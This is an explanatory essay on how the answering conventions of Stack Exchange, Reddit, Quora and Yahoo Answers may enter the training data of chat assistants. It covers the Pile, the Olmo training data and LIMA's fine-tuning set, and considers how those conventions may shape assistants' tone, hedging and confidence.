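# How the Answering Conventions of Online Forums Shape the Behavior of AI Assistants

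## How forum answers enter the training of chat assistants

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn to write by predicting large amounts of existing text. Some of that text comes from websites where people answered questions from strangers. The best known are Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers; Reddit, a collection of discussion boards called subreddits; Quora, where answerers usually write under their own names and can list their credentials; and Yahoo Answers, which ran from 2005 to 2021. Each site has its own answering conventions, which are written or unwritten rules about what makes a good answer. Users enforce them through votes, moderation or habit.

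AI assistants overclaim, stating things with more confidence than their accuracy warrants. They also hedge, weakening claims with words such as "maybe" or "it could be", and they give advice readily. To find out whether these habits come from forums, researchers would need to examine the training data, but developers have published only part of it.

An invented example shows what a convention is. A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep part of the deposit because of a few nail holes in the wall. The answers might run like this:

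- On Stack Exchange: "In most US states, no. Small nail holes are ordinary wear and tear. Look up your state's deposit statute for the deadline by which the landlord must itemize deductions. Please edit your question to add the state."
- On Reddit: "Former property manager here. They try this with everybody. Tell them you'll see them in small claims and watch the money show up."
- On Quora: "I have rented out apartments for nineteen years, and the tenant who taught me the most about deposits was a retired piano teacher." Six paragraphs follow.
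- On Yahoo Answers: "no they cant do that, my cousin got all his back. good luck!!"
- From a current assistant: "I'm sorry, that sounds frustrating. Small nail holes often count as normal wear and tear, though the rules vary by location. You could start by checking your lease and then send a written request. Would you like me to draft it?"

The legal content is nearly the same in all five answers. They differ in the reason the writer gives for believing it (a statute, an old job, a cousin) and in how much attention they give the asker's feelings. The assistant's answer somewhat resembles the Stack Exchange one, but a leaflet from a housing charity would read much the same way, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the assistant's style came from the forum. It helps to know first how forum text reaches a model, and how much of it does.

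### What a model can pick up at each stage

Developers train assistants in stages, and most keep the details private. But the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. These models are small next to the commercial assistants of late 2026, whose training may differ considerably.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which only continues text. It can learn every answering convention in its data, each tied to the context in which it appears, so the most likely continuation of a question laid out like a Stack Overflow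 post is a Stack Overflow answer. A base model therefore has no single answering style, although it can already answer questions. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models on chat tasks by writing "Question" before the user's text and "Answer" after it, and used the scores as a rough guide to how a model would perform after further training.

Mid-training is a shorter phase in which developers train a model on selected text to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, including 6.1 billion tokens of instructions with their answers and about 8 billion tokens of "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning from other models. Such data makes a base model less distinct from an assistant, and a trait in the model may come from earlier assistants rather than from people on the web.

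In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts, which makes one of its many possible styles the default. Developers tend to treat that style as quick to learn and separable from knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to test base models on real chat logs without rewarding chat style, so they compared a small model before and after fine-tuning and ignored the tokens that fine-tuning had made much more likely. Forum answers can enter directly at this stage. For example, some of the thousand training examples for LIMA, a 2023 model, came from Stack Exchange.

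Preference training, the last of the four, moves the model toward answers that people or other models ranked higher. A reward model trained on ranked answers often supplies the scores. The assistant can pick up any trait the higher-ranked answers share, such as length or warmth, even if nobody meant to teach it. Developers sometimes shape these traits deliberately. For the chat version of Olmo 3, they adjusted answer lengths in the preference data to encourage concise replies. Several public datasets use forum votes as the rankings.

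### Answers copied whole, and votes as a filter

Forum answers enter training most directly when they are copied into pretraining data. Stack Exchange is one of the 22 parts of the Pile, a public pretraining collection that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. In *The Pile* (2020), Gao, Biderman and colleagues give the size of the Stack Exchange part as 32 gibibytes. Training on the Pile goes through this part twice, so it makes up 5.1% of the text used. They kept at most three answers per question, each with at least three upvotes, and put "Q:" before the question and "A:" before each answer.

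That procedure preserves the answerer's wording, including any hedges, but drops the vote counts, the answerer's reputation score, and the comments, where other users often correct an answer or limit its scope. A model is therefore trained on the winning answer and little of the argument around it, so a confident answer that drew three objections looks the same as one that drew none. This could push models toward overclaiming, though that is a guess.

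The thresholds have since gone up. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used Stack Exchange in mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the data included only question-answer pairs with an accepted answer, at least three votes on the question and at least five on the answer. OLMo 2 was therefore exposed, late in training, to the conventions of answers that the site's users had approved. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the mid-training mixture as strictly filtered web text plus specialized data, much of it written or rewritten by a language model.

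Reddit's best-known contribution to training data is its users' votes, which OpenAI used to select text for GPT-2, its 2019 model. According to the page for EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, OpenAI built a dataset called WebText by collecting links from Reddit submissions with a score of at least 3, using the score as a proxy for quality. The dataset contained the text of the linked pages, mostly articles and blog posts, but not the Reddit comments. The common description of GPT-2 as a model trained on Reddit is therefore misleading for present purposes, since the style of Reddit replies could hardly have entered the training data this way. EleutherAI's own larger version, which covers submissions from 2005 to April 2020, makes up another 10% of the Pile, so Reddit's votes shaped about twice as much of that collection as Stack Exchange's answers did.

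Forum answers also influence training less directly, through quality filters. Much of the web text in OLMo 2's mid-training had to pass a classifier, a small program that scores pages for quality. Li, Fang and colleagues built that classifier for *DataComp-LM* (2024). They trained it to distinguish good text from random web pages. Their examples of good text were instruction-style answers, largely written by GPT-4, and high-scoring posts from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. A page from anywhere on the web therefore scores well if it reads like a popular explanation on that subreddit. This may be the broadest route by which forum conventions enter training, but a count of Reddit tokens would miss it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the subreddit's style enters the training data this way.

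It has become hard to count the forum text in pretraining data such as Olmo 3's. The institute's earlier collection, Dolma, listed Reddit and Stack Exchange among its sources, according to documentation from Oumi, a company that makes training software. An unsigned summary, *Dolma 3*, lists the newer collection as 76.1% Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 13.6% scientific PDFs and smaller shares of code, mathematics and encyclopedia text, with no separate entry for either forum. The Stack-Edu entry is source code from GitHub, despite its name. Common Crawl can still include forum pages, but how often they appear in training depends on quality scores. Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic and repeated the best up to seven times.

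### Reddit rewritten as flashcards

Reddit appears by name in Olmo 3's mid-training data, in a set called Reddit To Flashcards. Ettinger and colleagues chose subreddits with academic content, then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite post-comment pairs as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The pool holds 370 million items. The final mix used 101 million of them, which account for 5.9 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens.

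The flashcards made from Reddit are about 0.1% of everything the model read, but even a small amount of such text, late in training, has a measurable effect on what a model can answer. In a trial run, Ettinger and colleagues continued training on 5 billion tokens of flashcards mixed with 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The flashcards added 3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and over 2 points on a group of non-science tests. The trial did not examine the style of the model's answers.

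The rewriting preserves the topics and people's choices about what is worth asking. It may also preserve a commenter's factual mistakes where GPT-4o mini did not detect them. It almost certainly removes the commenter's manner, because dividing tokens by items gives an average of 58 tokens each, perhaps forty words for question, options and answer together. That leaves no room for a story about a professor, a credential such as "nurse here", or a reply that begins "actually".

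Turning a forum comment into a flashcard removes its hedges. Suppose a commenter on a history board writes, "Not my field, but I think it was the Dutch who built it." The flashcard version is a multiple-choice question that lists four nations and marks the Dutch as correct, with no place for "I think". If the flashcards affect a model's confidence at all, they probably raise it, because the format removes doubt that the commenter was right to express. This is an inference from the design of the set, and no published measurement of the effect is known.

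Rewriting can also be much lighter. The same mid-training mix includes 850 million tokens of mathematical reasoning from a collection whose problems come from the Art of Problem Solving forums. GPT-4.1 was instructed to tidy the wording and formatting of this reasoning while preserving every step and thought. But the original reasoning was written by a model rather than by forum users, so a dataset's origin in a forum is very weak evidence of whose writing style it carries.

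### Licenses and lawsuits

Commercial developers publish no such tables, and the main public evidence of their use of forums comes from contracts and court filings. Reddit and Stack Overflow each signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Google pays Reddit roughly $60 million a year, according to the investor site Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*.

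It is unclear whether Reddit will renew its AI deal with Google. On July 22, 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports that it would not. Two days later, *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), from the Spanish outlet Qué!, described the renewal as still under debate. Neither company seems to have announced a decision since. Investors had hoped for more such deals, and Reddit's share price fell 21% when its summer earnings report contained none, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026) reports that "other revenue", which includes licensing, was $48 million out of $895 million in the third quarter of 2026.

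Much of Reddit's quarrel with Google concerns search. Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear with the search results, and a reader who finds a Reddit thread summarized there has no need to visit Reddit. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, began to complain publicly about them that summer, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). Search also makes it harder to trace an assistant's traits to its training. An assistant with web access may sound like Reddit because it just fetched a Reddit thread, whatever its training contained, so a fair test has to be run with search off.

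Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped the site in breach of the user agreement. The suit was one of two running in late 2026. Anthropic moved the case to federal court but failed to keep Reddit's five claims there, as Rijo (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. The case could produce evidence of how much Reddit text Anthropic collected and for which stage of training, which would be more than any leading developer has volunteered.

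The other suit, filed in October 2025, targets the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that they took its posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that a win for Reddit would damage the open web. A Manhattan federal judge let most of the case proceed in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Legal representation was still being settled that autumn, and Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Perplexity gave up its choice of law firm.

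Stack Overflow still sells its data. In October 2026, a banner above its article *A look back before we look forward* (2026) advertised "Stack Data Licensing" as a way to improve AI systems. But that data is increasingly an archive. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the site's public database, reports that new questions fell from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a company vice president replied that articles declaring the site dead confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with its disappearance. The knowledge may well survive, but with so few new questions, a model trained on Stack Overflow today learns mostly how programmers answered one another in the 2010s.

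Very little is public about how chat assistants are trained on Quora and Yahoo Answers, and any figure for how much of either site went into a commercial assistant's training would be guesswork. The best-known Quora dataset, which the company released in 2017, consists of some 400,000 pairs of questions for training models to detect whether two questions mean the same thing. It contains no answers, so a model can learn from it how people ask questions on Quora but not how they reply. Researchers have also long used a set of about 1.4 million Yahoo Answers questions with their best answers, but mainly for classifying text by topic. Yahoo closed the site in 2021, so any Yahoo Answers text in newer models' training data must come from such datasets and old web crawls.

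### The hypothesis and its three rivals

Some traits of chat assistants may be forum conventions that survived training. For example, an assistant might open with "I'm sorry, that sounds frustrating" because its training data included boards where replies normally begin with sympathy. If so, a base model should already produce that line when a prompt looks like a post on such a board, and removing those boards from the training data should make the line rarer.

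But assistants could have learned courtesy from hired writers just as well as from forum answers. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs under written guidelines (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). If courtesy comes from guidelines that ask for it, it should appear rather suddenly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the model trains on the sample answers, and should change when the guidelines do.

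Synthetic data is a competing source of assistants' habits, and its role has grown over time. By the labels in Ettinger and colleagues' table, about 57 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens in Olmo 3 were synthetic, roughly ten times the Reddit portion, which is itself synthetic. An assistant that learned its sympathy from another assistant's output should resemble that assistant more closely than it resembles any forum, even in its favorite phrases.

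Preference training can make sympathetic openings common without any examples to copy, as long as the model sometimes produces one by chance and raters like it. The trait should then be weak after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and strong at the end of training. The concise replies of Olmo 3's chat version show that developers can shape a model's style on purpose at this stage, and they probably sometimes do so by accident too.

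These accounts overlap, which makes them harder to separate. GPT-4o mini presumably learned from forums before it rewrote Reddit content for Olmo 3, so a forum convention can reach a model through synthetic data and appear to have originated there. The contractors and raters had also read forums. Nobody seems to have run a direct test of the sites' conventions, which would fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each of the four sites, using matched answers to the same questions, and compare the resulting assistants.

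## What Stack Exchange, Quora, Reddit and Yahoo Answers reward in an answer

A researcher designing that test would first need to know how answers on the four sites differ. The written rules explain only part of the difference, because a site's archive holds mostly what its voters and moderators let through. A model trained on the archive therefore learns their preferences along with the information.

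### Stack Exchange removes the conversation

Stack Exchange's founders wanted each question to become a page that strangers would find through a search engine, perhaps years later. A greeting like "Hi Dave, hope this helps!" addresses only the person who asked, and other users may edit it out.

They treat other small talk the same way. Stack Overflow's *About Page 2.0* (2013), a blog post introducing a guide for newcomers, explains that good answers are easier to find without harmless but useless text around them. Its author conceded that a newcomer whose "thank you!" disappears without explanation will probably suspect "pedantic, manners-hating fascism". The answer box is for answers only, and users flag anything else, such as "I have this problem too", for deletion. Corrections and requests for clarification go in the comments, which the Pile's builders left out.

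Stack Overflow openly put accuracy above courtesy. *Stack Exchange is not a forum* (2012) argued that a site full of "impeccably polite misinformation" would be no use to professional programmers. The company wanted users who saw a wrong answer to vote it down, explain the mistake in a comment and post something better. The post did not defend rudeness, and argued that people who can vote have no reason to rant.

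Votes also pay. An answerer gains 10 reputation points for each upvote and 15 if the asker accepts the answer, and loses 2 for each downvote, according to *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users expertise*. One upvote therefore cancels five downvotes, which makes a wrong guess cheap, although many people who don't know an answer simply stay silent. Upvotes can keep arriving for years. One famous answer has more than 27,900 of them, which at ten points each would come to over 279,000 points, a total that only 105 users exceed. (A daily cap on points from votes makes the real sum smaller.)

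Speed seems to matter a lot. Around 2012, the median wait for an answer on Stack Overflow was about eleven minutes. Matthews (2014), in *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, analyzed the site's full public data and found that an answer's timing strongly predicted whether the asker accepted it. Similarly, *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that accepted answers were best distinguished by the delay before the answer, the answerer's reputation, the length of the code, and how closely the answer's wording resembled the question's.

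Those features, none of which concerns tone, suit an asker who has a broken program, tries the first plausible fix and accepts it if it works. Reputation is harder to interpret, because high-reputation users may write better answers or askers may just trust the score beside the name. The 2021 study also raises the concern that people seeking points will answer popular or easy questions with little care for quality.

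Stack Overflow appears to have no rule about how much to hedge, but Jon Skeet, for many years its highest-scoring user, gave advice on it in *Answering technical questions helpfully* (2009). He wrote that people should state something as fact, without a disclaimer, only when they have good reason to believe it. If someone disagrees, the writer should produce evidence. For a claim that one piece of code is faster than another, that means running both and timing them.

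Under Skeet's convention, readers can take an unhedged statement as a sign that the writer has grounds for it. The answers usually don't include the testing that justified the statement, so a language model trained on them could learn to write unhedged statements without having grounds for them. This is one plausible way for a good convention among people to lead to overclaiming in a model, though it is an inference from how the site works.

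Stack Overflow also has a reputation for being unfriendly. *Stack Overflow Culture* (Skeet, 2018) mentions many complaints that the site is too hard on newcomers. A better-known claim is that Stack Exchange users grow less polite as they gain status. That claim is based on *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), but the study's evidence on this point is narrower than the claim.

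Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected requests between users on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, such as "Could you say more about this?" They paid five people to rate the politeness of each of more than 10,000 requests. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to score the politeness of about 400,000 requests from 0 to 1. Stack Overflow users who had asked questions averaged 0.68 if they had low reputation and 0.64 if they had high reputation.

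That compares different people at one moment, so it cannot show whether anyone's politeness changed. The study found the change over time on Wikipedia, where editors became less polite after they were elected administrators. The Stack Overflow gap is also small. The gap between requests in the Python community, which averaged 0.47, and those in the Ruby community, which averaged 0.59, was three times as large. The requests also came from comments, so the study did not measure the politeness of answers.

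The gap between people asking for help and people responding was larger. In their comments, question-askers scored 0.65 for politeness and other users scored 0.52. If a chat assistant's courtesy came from a forum, Stack Overflow's helpers are an unlikely source, because the assistant answers questions as they do but writes more like the people asking.

### Yahoo Answers let the asker choose

On Yahoo Answers, the asker chose one reply as the "best answer". If the asker never chose, other users could vote. Answerers earned two points for any reply, even a useless guess, and ten for a best answer. Yahoo froze the site in April 2021 and took it offline that May.

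The Yahoo Answers form had an optional box labeled "Source(s)" below the answer. Some people pasted in a link, while others typed "personal experience" or "I'm a nurse", or left the box empty. The site wasn't strict about what counted as a source, so its archive has both citations and personal background in the same field.

Yahoo Answers moderators removed abuse, but they did not remove conversation as Stack Exchange's users do. The site had a category for jokes, where a typical reply was some version of "hahaha". In *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers*, Adamic, Zhang and colleagues (2008) studied a month of activity across the site, about 8.5 million answers to 1.2 million questions, and were surprised by how much of it was discussion. Users could post only one answer to a question and could not reply to each other, so they argued in their answers.

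Adamic and colleagues sorted the busiest categories into three kinds by the number of replies per question, the length of the replies, and how often the same people both asked and answered. In wrestling, politics and religion, people mostly debated. In categories such as fashion, pets and baby names, they swapped advice and opinions, and a baby-name question drew 24 replies on average. Programming and biology had shorter threads, with factual answers from people who rarely asked questions themselves. The expertise was broad but shallow. Of 100 randomly chosen programming questions, only one needed more knowledge than a student would have after a year.

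The team took equal numbers of best answers and other answers from the programming, marriage and wrestling categories, then fitted a statistical model to predict which had been chosen as best. Guessing would be right half the time. Using length alone, the model was right about 62% of the time, and longer answers were favored in all three categories. Adding the number of competing replies and the answerer's record raised accuracy to 73% for programming and 69% for the other two.

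Askers preferred longer answers, but only moderately. Length may partly stand in for content, since complete answers tend to be longer, though padding doesn't make an answer complete. In one of the paper's examples, somebody asks how to read a certain kind of file in the programming language C. One reply names a function, the other gives several lines of code, and the asker picks the code. In *Predictors of high-quality answers*, John, Goh and Chua found that high quality on Yahoo Answers was only weakly associated with length but strongly associated with completeness, accuracy and presentation.

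Askers also rewarded sympathy and agreement. They could leave a comment when they chose a best answer, and researchers have used these comments to find out why answers won. *Best answer selection criteria in a social Q&A site* sampled 1,200 of them, of which only 465 gave a specific reason. Adamic and colleagues cite an analysis of such comments in which accuracy, detail and other qualities of the content accounted for 17% of choices, while emotional support, agreement and similar social qualities accounted for 33%. People who explain their choice may be unusually grateful, so the true share of social reasons could well be lower. Still, Stack Overflow users seem very unlikely to give agreement as a reason for accepting an answer.

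People who concentrated on a few topics won somewhat more often in computing, science and mathematics. The link was weaker in family and relationships and absent in sports.

Answers on Yahoo Answers were better than the site's reputation suggests. In *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, Harper and colleagues (2008) sent questions to several services and compared the results. According to a university announcement of the work, *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), they asked 126 questions on entertainment, technology and business, including one about the best way to barbecue spare ribs, and a panel judged the answers.

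Harper and colleagues found that the best answers came from Google Answers, which paid its researchers, when the asker offered $10 or more. These answers were long and detailed, with many links. At $3, Google Answers did no better than Yahoo Answers, which was free. Yahoo Answers also beat reference librarians and an "ask an expert" site, and the researchers credited the size of its community. When many people reply, at least one reply is likely to be good, but the average reply may be much worse than the best one. A model trained on every reply would be trained on far more average replies than good ones.

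### Quora puts the writer first

Quora shows the writer's name and a credential, such as "flight attendant for 12 years", above the answer. Writers supply their own credentials, and readers largely have to take their word for them. MakeUseOf, a technology site, explains that a credential can be a formal qualification or simply experience with the topic, and that readers should check that it is relevant. Stack Exchange also displays users' standing, but as reputation points that they earn from other people's votes.

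A blogger writing as opoudjis complained that Quora had hidden credentials it considered "unhelpful" without telling the people who wrote them, who could find out only by opening their profiles and seeing yellow warning triangles. This is one annoyed user's account, but if it is accurate, Quora expected even these biographical lines to meet a standard.

Quora readers can upvote an answer and also follow its writer, who then has an audience for later answers on other subjects. This rewards a memorable voice in a way that Stack Exchange does not. *What does a good answer on Quora look like*, an essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, states, "A good Quora answer is not the same as a good answer." It advises recasting a sincere question in its strongest form, then answering with authority, opinions and, where possible, humor.

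That is one writer's taste, and there is much less evidence about what wins votes on Quora than on Yahoo Answers, but it fits Quora's incentives. Someone introduced as a flight attendant has an obvious reason to begin with a story about a flight, and a reader who enjoys the story may follow the writer whether or not it settles the question. The typical successful answer is probably more like a magazine column than a reference entry. Columnists can express doubt, but they rarely attract followers by saying "it depends."

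Quora's *Answer Policy*, an undated set of instructions hosted on an outsourcing firm's site, directs reviewers to a queue of answers that users have reported. Reviewers read each answer, though they may skim long ones, and either collapse it, which hides it behind a click, or delete it, depending on how serious the violation is. They don't trim a sound answer to its useful part, as is the habit on Stack Exchange, so anecdotes and asides survive.

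### Reddit leaves the rules to each community

Reddit's site-wide rules cover matters such as harassment and spam. Each subreddit decides what makes a good answer, and its volunteer moderators write and enforce their own rules.

The moderators of r/AskHistorians are among the strictest. Their stated aim, which History News Network quotes, is "serious, academic-level answers". They require answers to be original, in-depth and comprehensive, so a correct answer of two sentences can break the rules. Writers must supply primary and secondary sources if anyone asks, and Wikipedia doesn't count. The moderators also forbid jokes and anecdotes.

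On r/explainlikeimfive, the board whose popular posts helped train the DataComp-LM quality filter, depth could be a fault. Direct replies to a question have to explain something in terms a layperson can follow, and moderators remove jokes and bare anecdotes. The ideal answer uses an everyday comparison and leaves out most of the exceptions. Readers know the simplification is deliberate, but a model may not learn to label it as a simplification.

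On r/legaladvice, posters give their location because the answer usually depends on it, and moderators remove comments that are speculative, anecdotal or off-topic. If the tenant with the nail holes asked there about the deposit, the replies that stayed up would name a statute and a deadline. Moderators might soon remove a reply that began "Former property manager here".

The same tenant might go to r/AmItheAsshole to ask whether it was wrong to withhold the last month's rent in revenge. Replies there begin with a verdict, usually an abbreviation such as NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"), and aren't expected to cite sources. After a waiting period, the verdict in the top-voted comment becomes the thread's official label. Researchers have since used the board to test how language models judge people's conduct.

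These differences extend beyond the rules. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (Tran and Ostendorf, 2016) tested whether a program could tell subreddits apart by style alone. It used eight communities, including r/askscience, r/fitness and r/politics, and only threads with at least 100 comments. To separate style from subject, it kept 854 common or characteristic words and replaced every other word with its part of speech. This left mostly sentence patterns, with a little jargon.

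The program used these patterns to assign 86.5% of threads to the right community, choosing among eight communities and an "other" category. Chance would give 11%, and a program that used topics instead got 71%. Writing style identified a community better than topic did, even on boards devoted to a single subject. If eight boards on one site are this easy to tell apart, "Reddit style" is a doubtful category.

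Tran and Ostendorf also found that matching a community's style went with a better reception. They compared each thread's style match with its score and found rank correlations from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). For users, they compared style match with the number of well-received comments each person had written, and found correlations from about 0.30 to 0.45. They did not measure individual replies, so these results don't show that a reply in the community's style gets more votes.

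The result for users could also be explained by how often they comment. People who comment constantly have more chances to score well and more time to pick up the local style, so style might not win votes by itself. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing single replies. They ranked comments from six subreddits while controlling for topic and timing, and found that the language features that mattered varied between communities.

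*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) is the largest study of Reddit as a whole, covering 11 million posts in 100 subreddits. It estimates how features of the writing changed a post's odds of a high score, after adjusting for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. Each standard deviation increase in clarity raised the odds by about 40%. Posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds, and tentative language also lowered them.

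This last finding from Goyal and colleagues makes it more likely, but does not show, that Reddit's voters punish hedging in answers. If they do, that would support the idea that votes teach models to overclaim. But the study looked at opening posts, and readers may well be more tolerant of "I think" in a reply. The estimates are also causal only if no unmeasured quality affects both the writing and the score. For example, an author who hedges may simply have less to tell.

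Goyal and colleagues then compared the results with the written rules of the communities they audited. The rules mostly concerned civility and formatting, and none advised users on the kinds of wording that won votes. Regulars presumably learn this by watching what does well. A language model trained on highly rated posts could pick up the same unwritten conventions, so a site's written rules are only a rough guide to what a model learns from its posts.

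### The sites side by side

Because these sites reward different things, the claim that "the model learned it from forums" is too vague to test. A sympathetic opening would suit the Yahoo Answers category for cancer, but a Stack Exchange editor would probably cut it. Starting with a personal story suits Quora but breaks the rules of r/AskHistorians. A testable claim about where a trait came from has to name the site and, for Reddit, the subreddit.

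Few of the descriptions below are based on quantitative data. Adamic and colleagues measured the preference for longer answers on Yahoo Answers. The descriptions of how r/AskHistorians treats length, experience and sources come from its rules, and those of Stack Exchange's directness come from company posts. Most of the others, especially those about hedging, are judgments about what each site's rules and rewards encourage.

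| Site or board | Directness | Hedging | Length | Personal experience | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Solution first; users cut greetings and thanks | Acceptable for real doubt; a flat claim implies good grounds | As long as the fix requires, often mostly code | Little weight unless others can reproduce the result | Working code, tests, links to documentation |
| Quora | Often a story or a reframed question first | Little; an authoritative voice does well | Essay | Central, and on display beside the name | Largely the writer's own credential |
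| Reddit: r/AskHistorians | Context before conclusion | Suits gaps in the evidence | In-depth by rule | Moderators remove anecdotes | Primary and secondary sources on request |
| Reddit: r/AmItheAsshole | Verdict first | Little, since replies must pick a side | Often a few sentences | Common as support for a verdict | None expected |
| Yahoo Answers | Varies by category, from code to chat | Optional; a confident guess costs nothing | Often short, but askers favor longer replies | Common, sometimes entered as the source | Optional box, often empty |

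## Fine-tuning on forum answers and on other conversational sources

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs very little text to give a base model its default manner of answering, so the choice of example answers strongly affects how the assistant sounds. Researchers have fine-tuned models on Stack Exchange answers, how-to articles, chatbot transcripts and old etiquette manuals. Most measured only the overall quality of the resulting answers. A few measured traits such as tone, which makes their experiments more useful for tracing a habit to its source.

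### Why fine-tuning copies manner along with content

SFT adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compute over the example answer alone:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $A$ is the set of positions in the answer, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it.

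Suppose an example answer to the tenant with the nail holes begins "I'm sorry". If the model gives "I'm" a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. A legal word later in the answer, such as "statute", adds to the loss in the same way, because the formula has no separate terms for tone and content.

Facts differ from one training example to the next, but every example reinforces a shared opening, layout or level of confidence. This is probably why a model can learn a style from so few examples. The training objective also doesn't measure whether the model has any basis for a claim, so it doesn't discourage the model from copying an expert's unqualified statements without having the expert's grounds for them.

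Because the loss is summed over only the answer, the model is trained to predict only the answerer's words, whereas in pretraining the asker's words usually count too. Fine-tuning on Stack Exchange in this way would not train the model to write like the askers, who were the politer group in the study of Stack Exchange comments.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known experiment with forum answers is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. Crowd workers judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model that did have preference training, on 65%. These models are long obsolete, but the result persuaded many developers that a small, carefully chosen set of examples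 could turn a base model into an assistant.

By number of examples, LIMA is partly a model tuned on forum answers, as people often describe it. But the training loss is summed over tokens, so sources with longer examples carry more weight in it, and the sources differ greatly in length. The shares in the last column are calculated from the counts and average lengths that Zhou and colleagues report.

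| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens | Share of answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | about 527 | 31% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |
| Natural Instructions (a set of language tasks) | 50 | 92 | 1% |

Before the team cut off texts after 2,048 tokens, more than half of the answer text came from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles that anyone can edit. The cutoff lowered that share somewhat. WikiHow articles have questions as titles, but their writers are not replying to anyone. Only about a third of the answer text was written by people answering a stranger.

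Reddit supplied no advice. Zhou and colleagues remarked that highly upvoted Reddit answers tend to be humorous or trolling, and often get more votes than serious, informative ones, so they picked Reddit material by hand from two boards. They took 70 questions from r/AskReddit, without the answers, for the test set, and 150 prompts with stories or poems from r/WritingPrompts for training. Their remark was an unmeasured impression, and it would be a poor description of r/AskHistorians, where moderators remove jokes.

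The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves, in a uniform tone that they thought suited an assistant. Many of these responses acknowledge the question before answering it. Early trials suggested that this consistent format improved the model.

One of LIMA's published answers suggests how the sources combined. A parent asks how to help a bright six-year-old make friends. The reply begins "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" and adds that things can be tough for such children. It then gives bullet points that each start with a command, such as "Encourage her interests", and ends with a warm closing thought. The opening follows the researchers' own convention, and the bulleted commands look like wikiHow's. Little in the reply resembles Stack Exchange. These resemblances don't prove where each feature came from, because Zhou and colleagues did not retrain the model without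 their own examples to see whether the warmth disappeared.

### The filters had conventions of their own

Zhou and colleagues considered Stack Exchange answers close enough to the behavior of a good assistant to select automatically. They drew on 75 science and technology sites and 99 others, looked for high-scoring questions, and took the top answer if its score was at least 10. Then they dropped answers that

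- ran to fewer than 1,200 characters or more than 4,096,
- used the first person ("I", "my"), or
- referred to other answers or to the site.

They also stripped out links and images but kept code blocks and lists.

Only the score threshold depends on what Stack Exchange users liked. The other rules reflect the researchers' idea of how an assistant should write, and several conflict with the site's conventions. The minimum length of roughly 200 words would exclude the four-sentence Stack Exchange answer about nail holes, although it settles the question. Stripping links removes the documentation that answerers cite as evidence. The ban on the first person excludes an answer that reports "I timed both versions", the kind of support Jon Skeet asked for.

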